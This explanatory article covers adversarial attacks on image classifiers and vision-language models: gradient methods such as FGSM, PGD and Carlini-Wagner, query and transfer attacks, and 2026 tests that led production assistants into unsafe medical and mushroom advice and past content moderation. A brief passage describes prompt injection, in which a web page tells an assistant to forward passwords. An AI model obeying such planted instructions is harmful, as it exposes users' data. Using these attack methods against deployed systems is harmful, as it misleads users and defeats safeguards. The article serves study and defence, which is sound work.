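# Adversarial vulnerability of deployed image-recognition systems and its priority among AI risks

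## What is an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misreads it, usually while a person still reads it correctly. The best-known cases are photographs. If a network correctly labels a picture of a panda, changing the picture's colour values by well-chosen amounts too small to notice may make the network give it another label. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also uses the panda, which is the standard illustration. Other cases are physical. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition and black and white stickers that make a classifier misread a road sign.

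Vassilev and colleagues also count more than 11,000 papers on attacks against machine learning between 2021 and July 2024. This work raises two questions. The first is how serious the weakness is in the image-recognition systems that people use, which an attacker often cannot inspect and may reach only through a camera. The second is how much attention these failures deserve compared with longer-range risks, meaning severe or irreversible harms expected mainly from AI systems more capable than today's, such as loss of human control or catastrophic misuse. Answering either question requires more exact terms than "fooling an AI".

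### From pixels to an answer

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a public collection researchers have used for decades, is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, so it is stored as 784 numbers, each between 0 (black) and 255 (white). A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so an image of the common size of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. Programs usually divide each number by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1.

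An image classifier is a function that takes this list and returns one score for each label on a fixed list of labels. The scores, called logits, can be any numbers. A formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one: if $z_k$ is the score of label $k$, its probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Scores of 5 for "panda", 3 for "badger" and 0 for "bus" become probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 1%, and the classifier outputs "panda".

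A loss function measures how bad an answer is with a single number. For classifiers, it is normally the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label. With "panda" at 88%, the loss is 0.13; if the probability fell to 10%, the loss would be 2.3. During training, a program calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the network's internal weights, then shifts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The list of those responses is the gradient of the loss.

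An attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the image. This gradient has one entry for each colour value in the image, which gives the direction in which a small change to that value would make the answer worse and how much the change would matter. Most single changes matter very little, but the attacker can change all 150,528 values in the harmful direction at once. Attack algorithms differ largely in how they use the gradient.

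### Models without a fixed list of labels

Many newer systems start with a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers (an embedding) for other components to use. CLIP, a public family of such encoders from OpenAI, pairs an image encoder with a text encoder. *Generative Models* (2026) describes how they are trained together. Both encoders process a batch of pictures with their captions, a program compares every picture with every caption, and the loss falls as the encoders get better at matching each picture to its own caption. To classify a new image, the user writes the candidate labels into a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", encodes the phrases, and picks the one whose embedding is closest to the image's. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, treats the text encoder as a network that generates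 a classifier's weights from a description, so new phrases produce a new classifier without retraining. The similarity between image and phrase still has a gradient with respect to the pixels, which an attacker can use to find pixel changes that alter the classification.

A vision-language model (VLM) answers in text. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* describes an attack on PaliGemma 2, an open model from Google. An encoder converts the picture into tokens, the units in which a language model processes text, and the language model receives these in one sequence with the tokens of the user's question. The picture showed a red traffic light, and the question, which the attacker could not change, was whether to stop or go. The model answered "stop" to the unaltered picture. Four steps into the search for a harmful change to the picture, "stop" still scored 13.1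 against 11.8 for "go", which made it about 3.7 times as probable. After twenty steps the scores were 5.6 and 13.7, and "go" was roughly 3,400 times as probable as "stop". The model behaves here like a classifier with as many labels as there are tokens in its vocabulary, so an attacker can also aim for answers the designers did not have in mind. The same procedure made the model answer "eject" when the attacker chose that word as the target.

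### The formal definition

Write $f(x)$ for the label that a classifier gives to image $x$, and $y$ for the true label. Suppose the classifier starts out right, so that $f(x) = y$. An adversarial example is then an image $x + \delta$ with

$$f(x+\delta) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon,$$

where every colour value stays within its legal range. Here δ is the change, the bars stand for its size, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed.

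*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification* (2023) measures the size of a change to an image with the two usual norms. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The widely used L∞ budget of ε = 8/255 lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A pixel with red at 120, green at 64 and blue at 200 may end up with red from 112 to 128, green from 56 to 72 and blue from 192 to 208. A value of 3 can rise to 11 but can fall only to 0, the minimum.

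Budgets in the two norms are not interchangeable. If an attacker moves all 150,528 values by the full 8 steps, the L2 size of the change is about 12. Changing a single value from 0 to 255 has an L2 size of only 1, but it is more than 30 times the L∞ budget.

The budget is a rough proxy for whether people still see the same thing in the picture. Sliding a photograph sideways by a pixel can change many pixel values a great deal without anyone noticing, and real attackers don't have to stay within the budget. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, say the main misconception about adversarial examples is that the change must be as small as possible. An attacker would rather make the system give the wrong answer with high confidence, and will use whatever room for change the situation allows. Stickers on a road sign, for example, are in plain view. NVIDIA adds that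 invisibility may not matter at all where no human looks at the input, as with software that operates a computer from screenshots. Small budgets are best understood as a measuring convention that makes results comparable and guarantees that the true label has not changed.

### Who attacks, and how success is counted

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, argues that a claim of robustness without a threat model is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For example, an attacker with no limits could replace the image of the panda with an image of a bus.

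*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines two attacker goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, $f(x+\delta) \neq y$. A targeted attack must produce a wrong answer the attacker has chosen, $f(x+\delta) = t$, which is harder. With the printed eyeglass frames, avoiding recognition is an untargeted goal, and being recognized as a particular colleague is a targeted one.

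Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attack assumes full access to the model's weights, and therefore to its gradients. NVIDIA's traffic-light demonstration was a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights but may submit images and observe the outputs, or may prepare the attack on a surrogate, a different model that the attacker can inspect. Grey-box attacks fall in between. Vassilev and colleagues defend the study of white-box attacks, despite the strong assumption, because it tests a system against the worst case. That is a fair reason, but a white-box result does not by itself show how a product with secret weights would fare.

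An attacker may be able to change every pixel within a set limit, or only one region of a printed object. Success rates depend heavily on which changes are allowed, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, warns against comparing them across threat models or goals.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack within a stated perturbation budget. Suppose a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 test images right, and an attack at ε = 8/255 then makes it misclassify 500 of those 950. Clean accuracy is 95% and robust accuracy is 45%. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet the attacker's goal, is 500 out of 950, or 53%. If the goal had been to make the classifier label every image "bus", and it did so for only 100 of the 950, the same attack's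 success rate would be 11%.

Accuracy on unaltered images and accuracy under attack can rank models differently. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy as the attack budget grows, and use two hypothetical classifiers to show how the one that is more accurate on unaltered images can become the less accurate one under stronger attacks. Any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, since a better attack within the same budget can only lower it.

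### Failures that go by other names

Image classifiers also make mistakes in fog, on blurred pictures and in unfamiliar scenes, but nobody chose those conditions to cause an error, and Vassilev and colleagues leave ordinary inaccuracy outside their taxonomy. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes adversarial changes as "intentionally worst-case". *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared such changes with random noise on MNIST digits. The classifier still got 51% of the digits right when the noise was strong enough to leave them hardly readable, but adversarial changes about one sixteenth that size reduced its accuracy to zero. A model's accuracy under difficult conditions is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave under attack.

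In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds corrupted examples to the training data and the model learns a fault from them, whereas an adversarial example works on a finished model that nobody has tampered with. A backdoor attack involves both stages, because the attacker plants a response to some trigger during training, then shows the model the trigger once it is in use.

Written instructions in an image are another separate case, called prompt injection, which Vassilev and colleagues treat as a class of its own. If a web page contains a sentence telling an AI assistant to forward the user's passwords, an assistant that works from screenshots may read the sentence correctly, as a person would, and its mistake is to obey it. The practical danger can still be much the same because, as NVIDIA points out, the image is part of a vision-language model's prompt and can steer the output just as untrusted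 text can.

### Spam filters, and the papers of 2013

The idea is older than modern image recognition. Biggio and Roli trace it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, studied how spammers get past filters. Those filters were linear, meaning that they gave each word a weight and added up the weights. Spammers misspelled the words that counted against them and added innocent ones. The efficient way to do this was to start with the words that had the largest weights. In 2005 spammers moved the message into an attached image, and when filters began extracting text from images, spammers added random noise to the images.

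Many researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would resist attacks better than linear ones. Early in 2013, Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive attack evaded the nonlinear version in only 0.025% of cases. They suspected that the complexity of its function protected it. Biggio and Roli object that the attack was designed for linear classifiers.

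Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) altered inputs by following the classifier's gradient in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper reposted in 2017. They made a classifier of MNIST digits classify a "3" as a "7" with a total change in grey level of at most 5,000 out of a possible 199,920. The altered digit only weakly resembled a 7. Their main test used PDF files, where an attacker can easily add elements but can hardly remove any without breaking the file. Adding five to ten keywords got malicious files past a linear detector almost every time. An attacker who had never seen the detector's weights, and had only 100 sample files and the detector's verdicts on them, did nearly as well by attacking a surrogate trained on them. The attack was less effective against neural networks at first, because their gradient was close to zero over wide regions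 and the search stalled. Adding a term that made the malicious files look more like legitimate ones restarted the search.

Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness without studying spam or malware. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to find out what deep networks learn, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. They expected visible differences in the object or the background, but the changes they found were almost imperceptible. They made AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, label a set of randomly chosen photographs "ostrich" after it had classified them correctly, with an average distortion of less than two steps on the 255-step pixel scale. They found such changes for every image they tried in every network they studied. They also named the phenomenon. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, treats the two discoveries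 as concurrent because, although the paper by Biggio and colleagues came out first, his own earliest record of Szegedy's work is an e-mail from 2012.

Szegedy and colleagues also found that some adversarial examples made for one network fooled others, even networks that shared none of its training images. This mattered a good deal for later attacks on models whose internals the attacker could not see. On MNIST, between 5% and 8% of the examples fooled a network trained on entirely separate data, compared with 2% to 3% for random noise of similar strength. When the researchers enlarged the changes to the images by about 40% on average, the figure rose to between 22% and 50%, while the rate for noise of matching size stayed below 3%.

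## How is a small perturbation that fools a classifier found?

An attacker who has a model's weights can compute its gradients and use them to find an adversarial example by optimisation. Some methods, such as the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, limit the size of the perturbation and search within that limit for the one that most increases the loss. Others, such as DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, search for the smallest perturbation that makes the model output a wrong label.

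### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues start from a first-order expansion of the loss. Write $g_i$ for the entry of the gradient that belongs to colour value $i$, and $\delta_i$ for the change to that value. For small changes,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i.$$

The approximation treats the loss around the image as a flat slope. The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible while no $\delta_i$ exceeds ε in size, and can settle each term separately. Where $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is to raise the value by the full ε, and where it is negative, to lower it by the full ε. Hence

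$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big),$$

and the predicted rise in the loss is $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$.

A value with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient because the L∞ norm caps each value separately, so changing one value by the full amount doesn't reduce how far the others can move. Under an L2 limit, all the values share one allowance, and the best step for a constant slope is proportional to the gradient. For a targeted attack, the attacker calculates the loss for the label they want and moves every value in the direction that lowers it.

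The method needs only one gradient calculation per image. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated it on GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, using a photograph from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. They set ε to 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record after GoogLeNet rescales the pixels. GoogLeNet labelled the original picture "panda" and the altered one "gibbon". *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review of the field, describes the change as unnoticeable.

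On MNIST digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a much larger budget of 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white. They justified it by arguing that the digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them easily. A simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A neural network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers.

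### A worked linear example

The arithmetic of a linear model shows why such small changes can do so much. Suppose that the lead of "panda" over "badger" is a plain weighted sum of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image, and that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The budget is 8/255, or about 0.0314 on the scale from 0 to 1. (The example ignores values so close to 0 or 1 that they can't move the full distance.)

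An attacker who knows the weights lowers each value that has a positive weight and raises each value that has a negative one. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the effects add up:

$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 47.$$

Now let each value move by exactly the same amount, but up or down at random. Most of the effects cancel. The average shift is zero, and its standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of values:

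$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.12.$$

The two changes are the same size in both the L∞ and L2 norms, but the aligned change has about 388 times the effect of a typical random one, a factor equal to the square root of 150,528. If the lead starts at 2, as with scores of 5 for "panda" and 3 for "badger", a random change would need a fluctuation of more than 16 standard deviations to overturn it. The aligned change would overturn it at about 4% of its full size.

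The advantage of aligned changes over random ones also grows with the number of values, so an attacker can shift the score further in a larger image without changing any single value more. Goodfellow and colleagues show that with $n$ values and weights of average size $m$, changing each value by $\varepsilon$ can move the score by $\varepsilon m n$.

For a linear model, the fast gradient sign method is exact, because the slope is the same everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of unaltered digits and 99% of digits altered with ε = 0.25.

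Deep networks aren't linear, and whether their near-linear behaviour explains their weakness is a separate, disputed question. The gradient at the original image describes the slope only near that image. As the image changes, so does the gradient, and a direction that raised the loss at first may stop doing so. A figure in the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), taken from earlier work on ImageNet, suggests that this happens. The error rate under the fast gradient sign method stayed between about 63% and 69% as ε went from 2 to 32, although in a linear model a perturbation sixteen times as large would have had sixteen times the effect.

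### Projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy is to take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this as follows.

1. Add a random amount between −ε and +ε to each colour value, so that the search starts from a random point within the budget.
2. Calculate the gradient at the current image, and move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
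3. Project the result back into the budget. A value that has moved more than ε from its original returns to the limit, and a value outside the legal range returns to 0 or 1.
4. Repeat the gradient step and the projection a set number of times. An attacker with time to spare then restarts from another random point and keeps the most harmful image.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, each round is

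$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big).$$

For example, a red value of 120 might be allowed to move between 112 and 128, in steps of 2. If the search starts it at 125 and the gradient points toward more red, the first step takes it to 127. The second takes it to 129, and the projection returns it to 128. The other values have also moved by then, so the gradient may now point toward less red, in which case the third step takes the value to 126. The fast gradient sign method would have set the value to 112 or 128 in a single step and stopped.

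Taking more steps does not guarantee finding the worst possible image, because the loss can have many separate peaks within the budget and climbing from one starting point reaches only one of them. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The runs ended at many different points, in directions nearly at right angles to one another, yet their final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. The loss also levelled off after a small number of steps.

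An ordinary image therefore has many adversarial versions that are about equally harmful, so it hardly matters which one the attacker finds. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do significantly better than PGD. They acknowledged that isolated points of higher loss could exist, but argued that such attacks would have difficulty finding them.

PGD has since become the standard test of defences, as *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) notes. Comparisons of hardened models often use AutoAttack, a fixed combination of attacks that needs no tuning. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) selected its models from one such comparison, a ranking at ε = 4/255.

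### The smallest change that works

PGD shows whether a model fails within a given budget, but not how small a change would have been enough. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, approached that problem through geometry. A linear classifier with two labels divides the space of all images with a flat boundary. If $w$ is the vector of weights and $s(x)$ is the score, positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other, the shortest way across is straight at it:

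$$r = -\frac{s(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w,$$

which has length $|s(x)| / \|w\|_2$. In the linear example, with a lead of 2, this length is about 0.52, compared with about 12 for a change that uses the whole budget of 8/255. Each colour value moves by about a third of one step out of 255.

A real boundary is curved, so DeepFool repeats the calculation. It replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current image, moves to the boundary of that approximation, and starts again from there until the label changes. If there are several boundaries, each round moves to the closest one. The search tends to stop on the boundary itself, so the algorithm then enlarges the total change by 2% to cross it. DeepFool is an untargeted attack because the attacker doesn't choose the wrong label.

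To fool GoogLeNet, DeepFool needed a change whose L2 size averaged 0.19% of the image's. The fast gradient sign method needed 4.7%, with ε just large enough to make the network misclassify 90% of the images. Part of that gap comes from measuring by L2 size, since the fast gradient sign method changes every value by the same amount and isn't designed to keep the L2 size small. DeepFool took 0.8 seconds per image on an ordinary graphics card of the time, ten times as long as the fast gradient sign method.

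Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues believed their changes were close to the smallest possible but did not guarantee it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found much smaller ones. On Inception v3, a later network from Google, the average L2 size was 0.91 for DeepFool and 0.32 for their own untargeted attack. The lower figure is still an upper limit on the average distance to the nearest misclassified image.

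The Carlini–Wagner attack is targeted, and it treats the size of the change and the wrong answer as two parts of one sum to be made as small as possible:

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot h(x+\delta), \qquad h(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of label $i$ and $t$ is the target label. While another label has the highest score, $h$ is its lead over the target. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 for their main tests, so $h$ falls to zero once the target draws level. An attacker who wants a confident mistake can set a larger κ, which continues the search until the target leads by κ.

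The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two parts. If it is too small, the search changes the image too little and rarely succeeds, while if it is too large, the search succeeds with a bigger change than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore looked for the smallest $c$ that worked by trying 20 values, with 10,000 search steps for each.

Carlini and Wagner kept every colour value $x_i$ in the valid range by writing the altered value as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w_i)+1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, and searching over $w_i$. Earlier attacks of this type, including the one by Szegedy and colleagues, had used the ordinary loss in place of $h$. Carlini and Wagner compared seven formulas and found that the ordinary loss did worst, while the best formula needed changes about a third as large. They traced the problem to the ordinary loss's gradient, which is tiny around the original image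 and grows enormously on the way to the target, so no single value of $c$ suits the whole path.

Carlini and Wagner tested their attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that Inception v3 had labelled correctly. It reached the chosen label every time, even for the hardest of 100 randomly sampled targets. The fast gradient sign method reached a randomly chosen target in 2% of cases. A version of their attack for the L∞ norm also never failed, and they write that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel could produce any label. Their averages for targeted attacks are slightly higher, at about one and a half steps out of 255 for a random target and two or three for the hardest. The average for an untargeted attack is about one step. A person would be unlikely to notice any of these changes.

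An image file stores values in whole steps, so the ideal change in the linear example, a third of a step for every value, would disappear on rounding. An attacker could instead move a third of the values by one full step and get the same effect. Carlini and Wagner rounded all their results before counting successes. Where rounding weakened the attack, they adjusted single pixels until it worked again. Their L2 and L∞ attacks were mostly 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, but none took more than a few minutes per image.

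### One perturbation for many images

All these attacks compute a new perturbation for each picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single change $v$ that would work on most pictures. Their algorithm starts with $v = 0$ and goes through a set of sample images one at a time. If adding the current $v$ doesn't change an image's label, the algorithm uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that takes the image across a boundary, adds that change to $v$, and shrinks the result to fit the budget if necessary. It makes several passes, until $v$ fools a large enough share of the samples.

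With 10,000 sample images and a limit of 10 out of 255 on the change to each pixel value, the resulting perturbations changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new images, depending on which of six networks was attacked. With only 500 samples, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, the rate on GoogLeNet was still above 30%. These rates count every changed label, including labels that were already wrong, so they aren't quite the same as attack success rates. The limit is slightly above 8/255 and remains a common choice for this kind of attack, according to *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021).

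With a universal perturbation $v$, the attacker does the heavy computation before the attack. Fooling the classifier on a new picture then takes one addition per colour value and no further access to the model. The same $v$ often works to some extent on other networks too. However, the attacker does not control which wrong label the classifier assigns. On GoogLeNet, most of the altered images received one of a few dominant labels, perhaps because those labels occupy large regions of the space of images.

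### Undefended models in 2026

The networks in these experiments are about a decade old, and image models have changed a lot since. Many are now vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. Developers also often build on a public pretrained encoder. Anyone can download its weights, so the white-box assumption is realistic for that component.

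Ordinary training still gives little protection. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used network of the older, convolutional type, fell from 81.48% to 17.09% under the fast gradient sign method and to 2.00% under ten steps of PGD. However, the budget was ε = 0.1, which is about 25 intensity levels out of 255 and three times the usual 8. Changes of that size may well be visible, so these figures are poor evidence about imperceptible changes.

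In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used far smaller budgets on 42 public encoders, including vision transformers and several versions of CLIP. They left each encoder unchanged, trained a linear classifier on top of it to recognise 100 ImageNet categories, and attacked 994 images. Their main budget was an L2 size of 0.25, about one fiftieth of the L2 size of changing every pixel value in a 224 by 224 image by 8/255. They chose it because enough images were still classified correctly under attack to compare the encoders.

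ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, kept only 60.1% of its correct answers under ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) and 8.4% under 200 steps. Two convolutional CLIP encoders kept less than 5% under 50 steps. Results varied widely, though. DINO ViT-S/16, another vision transformer, lost only 2 percentage points more under 200 steps than under ten.

The count of correct answers somewhat overstates how well the encoders did. Huang and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right label still scored higher than the label that had been its closest rival on the unaltered image, so a third label could have scored higher than both. When they compared the right label with all the others instead, they found much the same pattern of losses across encoders.

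The gap between the results at ten steps and at 200 complicates the finding by Mądry and colleagues that the loss soon levels off. They had worked with small images and small networks. When Huang and colleagues strengthened the attack, 17 of the 42 encoders lost at least 20 percentage points, and the share of an encoder's answers that survived ten steps was unrelated to how much more it lost. They also ran 500 steps on a sample of five encoders, and in one group of images this overturned 27.9% of the answers that had survived 200 steps.

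The advantage of ten PGD steps over a single step, relative to the advantage expected if the slope were constant, did predict the later losses. In encoders where the slope changes quickly around an image, one step misses much of the possible damage and ten steps still miss some of it. Researchers have a reason to stop early, since testing all 42 encoders took about 2 hours on a graphics processor with ten steps and 41 hours with 200. But too few steps can make an undefended model look much more robust than it is.

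Huang and colleagues also ran an L∞ test with a budget of 0.375/255. Rounding each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 1/255 would erase a change that small, so the test measures the encoders' sensitivity more than what an attacker could do with an image file. The usual budget of 8/255 allows all the same changes and larger ones, so the encoders cannot do better at that budget against the best possible attack.

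## Can an attacker fool a model that cannot be inspected?

The attacks described so far need the model's gradients, which a company can withhold by keeping the model on its own servers. An attacker can still use the target model's outputs to search for a change to the image that fools it (a query attack), or prepare the altered image on a surrogate model and submit only the result (a transfer attack). Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, consider transfer attacks especially practical because they need little feedback from the target.

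### Attacks that query the target

Some services return a score with each label. An attacker could use these scores to estimate the gradient directly, by raising each colour value slightly, then lowering it, and comparing the two scores. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so one gradient would take 301,056 queries, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step.

Square Attack does not need the model's gradient. It picks a random square region of the image, shifts its colours as far as the perturbation limit allows, and submits the result. It keeps the change if the correct label's score falls relative to the others. Otherwise, it discards the change and tries another square. Against an undefended ImageNet classifier, this often produces a wrong label within a few hundred queries.

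If the service returns only a label, an attacker usually learns nothing from small changes to a correctly classified image, because the label stays the same. The Boundary Attack therefore starts with an image that the model already misclassifies, such as random noise or a picture of something else. It moves this image toward the original in small random steps and rejects any step that brings back the right label. The image looks more and more like the original but stays just on the wrong side of the model's decision boundary.

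HopSkipJump gets more information from each point on the boundary. The attacker submits a batch of copies with small random changes and records which ones the model still misclassifies. Adding the changes that kept the wrong label and subtracting those that didn't gives a rough estimate of the gradient. The attacker takes a step in that direction, then uses binary search between the new image and the original to find the boundary again. Attacks that use only labels typically need thousands or tens of thousands of queries per image, and the Boundary Attack may need hundreds of thousands before the change is hard to see.

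With a rate limit of 1,000 images a day, an attack that needs 300 queries fits into one day, while one that needs 20,000 takes almost three weeks. The attacker can spread the queries over several accounts but still has to pay for them, and an operator can easily spot a long series of nearly identical images. A rate limit does very little against a transfer attack, which may need only one submission.

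An attacker can also combine the two methods. *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack on VLMs, AttackVLM, that prepares an image on surrogates and then improves it by querying the target.

### How a transfer attack works

The attacker picks a source image, which people will see, and a target, which the model should perceive instead. The surrogates are usually public CLIP encoders. Because CLIP gives pictures and phrases comparable embeddings, the target can be either a picture or a phrase. The attacker then looks for the image $x$ that maximises

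$$\sum_{f} \cos\big(f(x), f(\text{target})\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x - x_{\text{source}}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

where the sum runs over the surrogate encoders $f$. The cosine is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. PGD does the search, with one addition: before each step, the program changes the current image at random, for example by cropping and resizing it.

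The crops and extra surrogates make the attack harder to optimise, which helps it work on other models. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of matching the altered image to the target. Matching the whole image to the whole target gave the highest similarity on the surrogates and the lowest success rate against commercial models. The paper's own attack, M-Attack, uses random crops covering between half and all of the picture, which forces it to put recognisable details of the target into many parts of the image. When Shahgir and colleagues trained networks to produce perturbations, a version with four times as many parameters did better on the surrogates and worse on the models it was meant to fool. A good result on the surrogates may therefore only mean that the attack has overfitted to them.

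Attacks on commercial services go back about a decade. In a 2016 paper, *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed optimising against several surrogate models and fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial image-recognition service. Google's chatbot Bard was harder to fool in 2023. According to Li and colleagues, the attack developed for it succeeded 22% of the time. In March 2025 they reported success rates above 90% for M-Attack against three OpenAI models, GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

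### Six production models in 2026

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, deliberately used an old and simple method, plain PGD. They reasoned that if the simplest known attack works, the real threat can only be worse. They ran PGD for 15,000 steps against a set of public CLIP encoders, with random transformations and, in most cases, a budget of ε = 8/255. They tested six production VLMs: GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick.

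Zhang and colleagues credit earlier papers with showing that perturbations made on public CLIP encoders transfer to production VLMs. One of these, *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2025), by Hu, Yu and colleagues, used a more elaborate attack, with several target images and additional transformations. Zhang and colleagues simplified the method and asked what an attacker could make a user believe with it.

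People trust these systems to check news photographs, compare products and give advice. An attacker can exploit that trust without getting the model to break any rule, because the model answers accurately about a picture that the user isn't seeing. To plan an attack, Zhang and colleagues first imagine an attacker with complete control over what the model perceives. Even this attacker couldn't make a model with access to current news answer "Elon Musk" when a user asks who died today. But if the user sees a headline about a billionaire's death and asks "who is it?" while the model perceives a photograph of Musk, the model correctly answers "Elon Musk" and the user wrongly concludes that Musk has died.

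Their largest test of recognition used photographs of ten public figures. They altered each photograph once toward each of the other nine people, which gave 90 images. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 decline to identify people in such photographs, so the test covered the other four models. A separate test used eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing and the attacks of September 11. The researchers altered all eight toward the phrase "fake news" and asked each model five times whether each photograph was authentic.

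| Model | True person missed | Chosen wrong person named | "Fake" verdicts on historical photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 95.6% | 54.4% | 97.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 87.8% | 48.9% | 47.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.6% | 35.6% | 67.5% |
| Gemini | 84.4% | 22.2% | 100% |
| GPT 5.4 | declines | declines | 67.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | declines | declines | 37.5% |

*Results from Zhang and colleagues. The Gemini row combines two models: Gemini 3.1 Pro for the people and Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview for the historical photographs.*

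Hiding someone's identity was much easier than making the model misidentify them as a particular other person. The targeted attack worked better when both people had the same gender, although ten people are too few to say much about that. A targeted success rate of 22% may be enough for a real attacker, who can try other photographs of the same person and post only the one that works.

The "fake" verdicts are harder to interpret. Each model gave only 40 answers, so Claude's 37.5% is 15 answers. The photographs had also been altered, and some models can detect this. When Zhang and colleagues showed Claude, Grok and ChatGPT an original next to its altered version and asked which had been manipulated, all three picked the right one and cited the visible noise. Some of the "fake" verdicts may therefore be correct about the file, but they would still mislead a user who took them to mean that the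 moon landing never happened.

The other demonstrations used one or a few images each. The researchers altered a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects, to resemble a prenatal supplement. Five of the six models called the product safe during pregnancy in all five attempts, while Gemini identified the medicine and gave a warning. The Grok assistant on the social network X endorsed eating a death cap, one of the most poisonous mushrooms, after the researchers altered its picture to resemble an edible species.

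Shopping advice was just as easy to change. All the models recommended a $440 watch over a $50 one until the researchers altered the picture of the $50 watch to make the models mistake it for a Rolex. All the models then recommended the $50 watch. Given a screenshot of Amazon search results, ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in assistant, recommended a watch made of candy. The attacks also got prohibited images past automated content moderation in most attempts.

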